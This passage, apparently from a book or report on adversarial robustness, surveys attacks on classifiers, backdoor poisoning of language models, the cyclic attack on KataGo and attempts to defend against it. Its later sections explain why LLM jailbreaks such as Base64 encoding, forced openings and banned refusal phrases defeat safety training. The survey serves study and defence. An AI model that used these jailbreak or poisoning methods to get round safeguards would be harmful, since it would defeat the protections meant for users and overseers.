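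The formula can also underestimate an adversary who learns from failed attempts. AI4I (2026) tested two Anthropic models, making roughly 50,000 attempts on each with fixed disguises such as ciphers. At most 0.2% of these attempts succeeded on either model. Most of the successful jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites.

### How adversaries find failures

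Adversaries with a copy of the model can calculate how to change an input to cause an error. The *gradient* of the loss shows, for every pixel of an image, whether making it slightly brighter would push the model toward a wrong answer or away from one. Attackers adjust the input using the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the model's internal numbers. This white-box method needs few tries, but it requires access to the model's internals. Companies usually keep those secret for their commercial models, but anyone can download an open-weight model.

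Without access to the model's internals, an adversary can still send inputs, observe the answers and keep whatever changes seem to help. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider a limit on queries the main countermeasure. In the example above, a limit of 100 tries would reduce the chance of finding an error to about 1%, but an attacker with 500 accounts would again have 50,000 tries.

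Attackers can also develop attacks on a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with a small set of inputs, had the target model label them, and trained their own model on those labels. They then altered each input in the direction that most affected their model's output and repeated the process with the new inputs. After a few rounds, they attacked their own model, whose internals they knew, and sent the inputs that fooled it to the target. Classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of these inputs, respectively. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reached the same rates against Amazon and Google with only 800 queries. Random noise was useless for training the substitute, so the choice of queries mattered more than their number.

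Those were simple classifiers by today's standards, but attacks still transfer between models. Fenaux and colleagues tried nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of which were defended, meaning they had been trained to resist attacks. The attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. On one standard set of small pictures, undefended substitutes reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by about 49 percentage points more than defended substitutes did, while defended substitutes did better against defended targets by about 5 points. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended substitutes, so they understated the damage by a factor of up to 3.7. A transfer attack may need only one query to the real target, which makes a query limit much less useful.

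People can also find failures without any calculation, as the Marines did. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Competitors like these think of attacks that no automatic search was set up to look for, though they take longer to try each one.

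### Why many tiny changes add up

White-box attacks on images can work with changes too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε should raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the score in the same direction. With n input values and an average weight of size m, the score moves by

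ε × m × n

The largest change to any one pixel is still ε, however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, which in one of Goodfellow and colleagues' examples was the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Changing one value by ε then moves the score by an average of 0.00007, but changing all of them moves it by about 10.5. In a two-class classifier, that is enough to turn 99% confidence in the right answer into 99.7% confidence in the wrong one.

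Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by ε × m × √n, about 0.03 here, which is 1/388 as much as the attack moves it. A camera system can therefore work despite a lot of visual noise and still fail when an attacker adds a much fainter, calculated pattern.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. A change that large is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. For neural networks, which are not linear overall, they used the gradient in place of the weights:

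δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

This takes only one gradient calculation. It made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The attack clearly works, but the linear explanation for it may be incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that consist of many linear pieces. It found that an input and its altered copy lay on different pieces, although they would lie on the same one if the simplest version of the explanation were right. The path between them also crossed more boundaries between pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. It does refute the assumption that the network is linear around each input, but small effects can still add up across many pieces if most of them slope the same way.

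### What do these attacks show?

Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples* and disagree about why they work. Some think the attacks reach regions that the training data never covered. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers of their day to a "Potemkin village" because they worked well on natural data but failed on improbable inputs. If this is right, attacks limited to images that the data source could have produced should mostly fail.

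*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested that prediction on an artificial image task with practically unlimited training data. The network's ordinary mistakes were hard cases near the true boundary between the classes, while its adversarial mistakes occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious to a person. Confining the attacks to images that the task could generate eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors, and the rest resembled ordinary hard cases. The training distribution left out the regions that the attacks used, so more examples from it would not have covered them. Broadening the distribution by adding random noise to the training images had a similar effect to confining the attacks.

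Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that networks use real but fragile patterns inside the training distribution. They call a feature *useful* if it tends to agree with the correct label, and *robust* if it still does after the adversary makes the most harmful change allowed. A faint texture might reliably indicate a cat in ordinary photographs, but an attacker could add it to a picture of a dog without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards a network for using the texture as much as for using the cat's ears. Such a pattern may keep working wherever nobody tampers with it, unlike the shortcuts that stop working in a new hospital or on a beach.

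If they are right, adversarial changes should contain information about ordinary images. To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each picture slightly so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabeled each picture with that class, so most of the pictures looked mislabeled to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of normal, correctly labeled pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

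Some of that accuracy might come from traces of visible features that the alterations left behind, a possibility the researcher Gabriel Goh examined. A stricter version of the experiment makes it unlikely that these traces explain all of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues always moved each class to the same wrong class, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". A network that relied on the visible features would then consistently learn the wrong answer and do worse than chance. The new network still scored 43.7%. This is strong evidence that at least some attacks use patterns that do predict the label. Separately trained networks can learn the same patterns, which would help explain why attacks transfer between them.

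Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't directly use fragile patterns "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained model. Training a new network on the attacked images, with the attacker's labels, can help distinguish these bugs from examples that do use fragile patterns. If the network then does well on ordinary images, the attack used a real pattern.

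Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, think that the attacks need no special explanation beyond a network's ordinary errors on noisy pictures. Suppose we add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture, and a linear model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

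d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, d is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, away from the original. A 1% error rate at that distance therefore implies an error 24 times closer. Almost all of the random noise goes in harmless directions, while an attacker spends the whole change on the harmful one.

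Real networks roughly followed this formula. One network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a photograph "miniature poodle". At that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, an attack found an error at 0.024, so the noise rate for one wrong class is little help in predicting the distance to errors in other classes.

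Ford and colleagues predict that resistance to noise and to small attacks will rise together. They found that training on noisy pictures improved both, and so did *adversarial training*, which means training a system on attacks made against it. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with noise barely helped, and their systems still misread 86% to 90% of attacked digits. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues used no more noise per pixel than the attack did. On 784-pixel digits, random changes of that size shift a linear score only about one twenty-eighth as much as the attack does. Ford and colleagues used much more noise per pixel than a small attack needs.

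These accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A cat texture may be a real pattern in the training distribution even though the distribution never contained a dog with a cat texture. Errors on noisy pictures could come from the same mismatch. But the accounts can be tested in different ways. If uncovered regions are the main cause, confining attacks to natural images should remove most errors on real photographs as well as in an artificial task. If fragile patterns are the main cause, networks trained on attacked images should keep doing well on ordinary ones, and attacks confined to natural-looking combinations of those patterns should still succeed. A defense that greatly increased the distance to the nearest error without reducing errors in large noise would be evidence against the noise account.

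A newer explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can then make small changes to many unrelated features that together disturb a target feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents this as at least one cause, while noting that no explanation is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The superposition explanation is also compatible with the one based on fragile patterns. Using an artificial dataset where the researchers knew in advance which features were fragile, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training discarded exactly those features, leaving the network with fewer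 features to store.

### Do real adversaries need tiny changes?

This might matter little for security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that people could not notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because viewers who want to watch the match will accept the change. Malware has to keep working, but it need not resemble an earlier program. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face can use any object. The best-known example in the research literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over would be easier.

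This argument is about what adversaries do, so it does not settle the dispute over causes. If it is right, records of real attacks will mostly show large changes that take little effort, and a defense against tiny changes will do little to stop them. The masks and wigs at ID.me and the cropped phishing pages fit that prediction. The Marines' box fits too, although it was used in a game rather than a real attack.

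Subtlety still has some value, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge, because a less noticeable attack may work for longer and is easier to deny. They also accept that there are reasons unrelated to security for studying tiny changes. But the usual mathematical limit on the size of a change is a poor guide even to what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it counts as a large change because so many pixel values differ.

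### Planting the failure in advance

An adversary who can alter the training data can create a failure instead of searching for one. In a *backdoor* attack, they add examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. Clean tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them. The adversary knows the trigger, but a tester would have to guess it. If it is a random string of ten lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million different strings would have less than one chance in 100 million of finding it.

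To poison a language model, an adversary must control some of the vast amount of internet text it trains on. Researchers used to express the amount required as a percentage, which made large models look safer because a fixed percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

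The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers taught an existing model to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

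Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

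In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more dangerous backdoor can survive. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. With an ordinary-looking trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. On clean tests, the poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones.

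Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look more reliable than it is on a single try. By the search formula, an average success rate of only 8% per try could produce the 92.7%, though the true average may be much higher. Hu and colleagues also used far more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues did, about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). But the largest model still issued the command in some cases when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

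## Are more capable systems harder to fool?

A more capable system makes fewer mistakes on average, almost by definition, and may lose less accuracy when conditions change by accident. An adversary may still find mistakes to exploit, because a mistake can be too rare to affect either measure and still be easy to cause on purpose. The strongest evidence comes from the board game Go. Programs have played it better than the best humans for most of a decade, yet some of the strongest programs have lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

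### Training by self-play

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one color form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests plausible moves from a board position and estimates who will win. The search plays those moves forward, applies the network to the resulting positions, and corrects the first estimates. Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

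In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains how the program improves through *self-play*. KataGo uses search to play both sides of a game. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of the game. The better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for the next round of training.

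The program therefore generates its own training distribution. Because it plays both sides, positions that arise only after moves it rates as poor rarely come up. Some errors can also persist because both sides share them. If the network wrongly rates a certain shape as safe, its owner has no reason to defend it and the opponent has no reason to attack it, so few games end in a way that would correct the rating. Volunteers have contributed about 4.7 billion rows of training data to KataGo's public training run, according to its website, but Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions.

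Any program, good or bad, scores 50% on average against an exact copy of itself, counting a draw as half a win. An adversary cares about the program's lowest average score across all possible opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock scores 50% against itself and 0% against an opponent that always plays paper. Mathematicians have proved that idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real training run on a game as large as Go has no such guarantee.

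### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to be the opponent that KataGo handles worst. They had gray-box access, which let them run KataGo's network on any position but not see its internal numbers. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

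The first successful adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed before removing them. Under the scoring rules KataGo was using, those stones made the territory worthless. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that prevented early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

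Repeating the attack against the patched program exposed a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

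This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which searched with 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. They had removed the patch against early passing for these games, so it didn't cause KataGo's losses. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 84%) when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, over 2,400 times as many. That much search takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

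The adversarial program that beats KataGo, a Go program stronger than professional players, loses to amateurs. Ordinary rankings of strength therefore did not predict who would win. An early KataGo network also withstood the attack that worked on the strongest one, although the early network had weaknesses of its own.

The Go expert Kellin Pelrine, who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used cyclic attacks by hand against several other leading programs. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.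 Pelrine's success matters more for security because he found a general idea that he could adapt to each opponent. An attacker could learn such an idea from a program anyone can download and use it against one that is kept secret.

Millions of self-play games and years of use by Go enthusiasts had not revealed this weakness. People found it when they looked for it, as they had with the flaw in the Marines' detector.

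### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They argue that Go should be a favorable setting for such defenses because the programs are far better than people, an adversary can only make legal moves, and learning to resist attacks need not make a program worse at ordinary games.

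Training KataGo on the known attack stopped the original adversary from winning any games. The researchers then retuned that adversary against the defended network, using 8% of the computing power used for the defense. The retuned adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy.

A different adversary found a trick that doesn't involve a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used the rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from taking a stone back. KataGo's input already marks the moves this rule forbids, so missing information doesn't explain the blunder.

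The second defense was a simulated arms race. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, which gave it far more practice against attacks than the official training had. The final version beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but it remained vulnerable to the one from the last round and to others trained separately.

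The third defense replaced the network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers combined information from neighboring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group was safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate any part of the board to any other. With enough search, it reached what they estimated was the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. But it had the same weakness, and even the original adversary, which had never played a program of this kind, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

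The win rates depend heavily on how much KataGo was allowed to search:

| KataGo version or defense | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 network, no defense | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | retuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
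| Nine rounds of attack and defense | separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | last-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round version faced different adversaries at the two settings, so the difference between 81% and 42% doesn't measure how much extra search helps. The adversary that achieved 81% was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target. It almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits, where the original attack on the undefended network had still worked. The last-round adversary kept winning at much higher settings, but training it took 26% as much computing power as training its target.

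The defenses did help. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes stopping any fixed attack as "quick and easy", and each new version in the arms race soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. New attacks also took more computing power. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. Wang and colleagues had already found that retuning against a defended network took more computing power for each extra percentage point of wins, and they thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo take too much computing power to exploit.

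The defended versions were still far from robust. The successful attacks differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and defend against all the variants about equally well, but each variant was partly new to the network. Human experts could also carry out several of the attacks on the defended versions by hand.

### Why the rings are hard to learn

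Wu's explanation in the Go Magic interview involves a shortcut like those in image recognition. An *eye* is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. Some eyes are false, because the opponent can eventually break up the stones around them. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule works for nearly every group, but it can fail when a group loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, two eyes that look false keep the whole group alive.

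A network that has learned something like this rule will do well in almost every game but misjudge some rings. People make the same mistake at first, but they usually understand the exception once someone explains it. KataGo seems to need many examples covering different sizes and arrangements. Wu says nobody is entirely sure why, so this explanation of the error is plausible but not established.

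Convolutional networks aren't the whole cause, since the vision transformer failed too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against an equal that chooses moves the same way has little need to explore. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or aiming directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Such methods have produced expert programs for poker and Stratego, but neither group of researchers tested them on this weakness in Go.

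KataGo can fail on rare positions even without an adversary. Wu describes a problem from a Japanese collection of the early 1700s, in which one player has more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture at once, but only by losing a larger fight. KataGo's ordinary networks were "basically hopeless" at it. Wu then trained a network on games that started from that position, and within a week it found promising moves that were absent from the analyses he had seen. KataGo had lacked the right examples more than general skill, and Wu could supply them because he knew which position to train on.

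### Where KataGo stands in 2026

The newest KataGo network in these attack experiments dates from May 2024. The program has improved since then, and its website announced a very strong new network in April 2026. KataGo has also released transformer-based networks, according to AI Sensei's undated notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. We therefore can't tell from the published win rates how often a newly trained adversary would beat KataGo today.

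Wu's own assessment is the best guide. In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, he said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more of them. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". The number of possible combinations is too large to cover by hand, and he expects that some large enough ring with the right surroundings will still cause an error. (The recording may be somewhat older than the article.)

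Changes to the network may help more than the first transformer experiment suggested. In their 2025 paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated transformer layers with convolutional ones. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this reduced the measured chance of a successful cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This large improvement comes from a *static test*, which uses a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. They didn't train a new adversary against their network, and Tseng and colleagues had found that stopping old attacks was the easy part. They also trained the two networks in this comparison on human games instead of self-play, so the result provides little evidence about whether self-play would leave the same gap.

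In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he started each game with a two-stone advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes solid, territorial play in the deciding game, with nothing resembling a cyclic attack. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin had asked for the two stones because people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Pelrine is a far weaker player, yet he had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won. Neither result can substitute for the other, because Shin's match tested KataGo against a strong opponent who played normally, while Pelrine's games tested it against an opponent who knew its weakness.

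Unfamiliar situations can unsettle human experts too. In the first game, KataGo's second move was unusual, and Shin thought it lost about a point. But it also made a month of his preparation useless, he said, and he never got to play the game he wanted. He recovered and won the next two games without needing thousands of examples of that opening.

### Broader training and natural shifts

Go may be an unusually bad case because a self-play program trains only on the games it produces, while many other systems learn from material that millions of people made for different purposes. Image recognition provides good evidence that such broad training narrows the gap when nobody is trying to cause a failure.

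In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the image model CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it to match 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, CLIP got 76.2% right without having trained on ImageNet's own examples. An older network, ResNet-101, got the same score after training on them. On ObjectNet's oddly placed objects, however, ResNet-101's accuracy fell to 32.6%, while CLIP's fell only to 72.3%. On sketches, ResNet-101 got 25.2% right and CLIP got 60.2%.

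Because the two models scored the same on the ordinary test, a better score there can't explain CLIP's advantage on the other collections. Much of the advantage probably came from the training data. Internet images include many drawings and odd camera angles, so a sketch that was out-of-distribution for the older network may have been fairly ordinary for CLIP. Alex Fang and colleagues tested several possible explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022) and found that the diversity of the training data accounted for most of the gain.

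A model's average accuracy can rise while its resistance to natural shifts falls. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet's examples, its ImageNet accuracy rose to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly. A buyer who compared the two versions by their ImageNet scores would have chosen the one that was slightly less accurate on the shifted collections.

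CLIP was much better than its predecessors at recognizing apples in strange places, but its broad training had also taught it to read words in pictures, which adversaries could exploit. Gabriel Goh and colleagues, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. The written word would not have misled a network that couldn't read.

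### Average scores and consistency

A high average score can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a very capable model has a 97% chance of correctly answering each version of an easy question. If its errors were independent, it would answer all of five close variants correctly only about 86% of the time (0.97^5).

Real errors probably cluster on particular questions, which would make the decline smaller. The relevant figure for a user who asks a question once is 97%, but an adversary who can rephrase a request and try again benefits from every inconsistency.

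Which errors remain also matters. If most of a model's errors came from misreading images, and extra reasoning corrected few of them, a camera-based security system would gain less from a more capable model than one would expect from the model's scores on written questions.

### Does scale favor attackers or defenders?

The Go experiments compare a handful of programs. A more systematic way to study capability is to train models of many sizes, attack them in the same way, and compare the results. Nikolaus Howe, Ian McKenzie and colleagues did this for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), a study led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They used models with several million to more than ten billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as separating spam from ordinary email.

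Without special training against attacks, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Size did help after training on attacks, since larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist them. But larger models also used more computing power per example, and needed more in total to reach the same level of resistance. Attackers' success rate rose smoothly as they used more computing power on each attack.

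To see who comes out ahead, suppose a defender spends an amount D of computing power on training against attacks, and an attacker then needs an amount A to keep the same success rate. A simple model of the relationship is

A = c × D^s

where c depends on the model and s describes how fast the attacker's costs rise. If s were 1, doubling the defender's spending would also double the attacker's. If s were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would raise the attacker's costs only tenfold. For every model they studied, Howe and colleagues found that attackers could keep up with a smaller proportional increase than the defender's, which corresponds to a value of s below 1.

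They also found signs that larger models might shift the advantage to defenders in the long run. In the formula, a larger model could do this by raising c, which would increase the effort every attack needs from the start. KataGo's defenders saw something similar when extra search made some attacks fail. But all the language models in the study were much smaller than today's leading systems, so a lasting advantage for defenders is an extrapolation. The effort an attack needs can also drop abruptly when someone discovers a better method, as the Go researchers did when they switched from early passing to rings.

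## Why do language models' safeguards fail on unfamiliar requests?

KataGo misjudges some rings of stones because self-play rarely produced them. Language models train on far more varied material, and they can usually still understand a harmful request after an attacker rewrites it in an unusual form. But the training that should make them refuse often doesn't generalize to such forms.

### What each stage of training teaches

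During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Predicting well requires knowledge of grammar, facts, foreign languages, programming and a lot of trivia, such as how people encode messages. Developers then train the model on a much smaller and narrower set of conversations so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. In the most common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare answers, developers fit a reward score to those choices, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

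This second stage makes harmful answers less likely, but it doesn't delete the ability to write them. The usual objective rewards good answers and also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. For a single request, the best balance between these two aims is

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × e^(r/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", P₀ is the answer's probability before this stage, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Comparing refusals with compliant answers gives

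odds of refusing = earlier odds of refusing × e^(Δr/β)

where Δr is the extra reward for a refusal. Suppose the model would originally have refused a plainly worded harmful request half the time, which is odds of 1, and the reward multiplies those odds by 10,000. The trained model will then comply about once in 10,000 tries. An attacker can improve on that by reducing either factor on the right.

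### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, named two ways for safety training to fail, and they correspond roughly to the two factors.

*Mismatched generalization* occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover. The main example in "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A large model learns Base64 during pretraining, but its safety training probably contains few harmful requests in that form. If the learned preference for refusing doesn't carry over to Base64, the model answers as if it had never had safety training. Rare languages, ciphers and unusual output formats can have the same effect.

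In *competing objectives*, the attacker sets helpfulness against safety. Some attacks add harmless-looking instructions about how an answer should begin or which phrases it should avoid, so that a refusal becomes a very unlikely continuation. The multiplier may still be 10,000, but if the earlier odds of refusing drop to one in 100,000, the new odds are only one to ten, and the model refuses about 9% of the time. (A real network only approximates this formula.)

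Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none. The most effective combination of techniques raised these rates to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. On each model, at least one of 28 attacks worked for every request. The three best attacks were about as successful on 317 other requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks.

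GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when the instructions required an agreeable opening, compared with 6% when they required a neutral greeting. It complied with 25% when the instructions banned typical refusal phrases, and with none when they reversed the ban. These results support the competing-objectives account, although the first comparison is only seven successes against two, out of 32 requests.

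The evidence for mismatched generalization is more mixed. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64 and complied with 3% of them, while GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34%, so its new ability had created a new weakness. But when the request was in Base64 and the answer was not, GPT-4 complied with 9%. Most of the effect therefore came from encoding the answer too, perhaps because a refusal is harder to begin in Base64. Wei and colleagues note that the forced openings exploit the same difficulty, so their clearest example of mismatched generalization seems to depend partly on competing objectives.

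Training against a known type of attack helped only with that type. Claude resisted every role-play attack in the study, and even refused a harmless request presented as role play, but other attacks still worked. Thirty techniques can form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, so developers can't train on each combination separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

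### Can safety training be made broader?

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested mismatched generalization on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They combined three familiar techniques: an educational framing, an expert role and a side task. The educational framing alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, while all three together succeeded in five. They conclude that the model had learned to resist each technique but not the combination.

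The results do not fully support that conclusion. Shida and colleagues report no separate figures for the expert role or the side task, and the educational framing plus the side task already succeeded in five categories. The side task alone might account for most of the effect. With only seven categories, the 95% confidence intervals are also very wide, from 0.4% to 58% for one success and from 29% to 96% for five.

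A more encouraging result comes from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They tried to make refusals independent of wording by using two copies of a model. One copy, which stays frozen, receives a plain harmful request. The other receives the same request inside a jailbreak and writes an answer. For each token of that answer, training calculates

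δ = log P(token | jailbreak, trained copy) − log P(token | plain request, frozen copy)

and adjusts the trained copy to reduce the average difference. If it starts to comply, it produces tokens that would be very unlikely after the plain request, so δ is large. Refusing as the frozen copy would keeps δ small.

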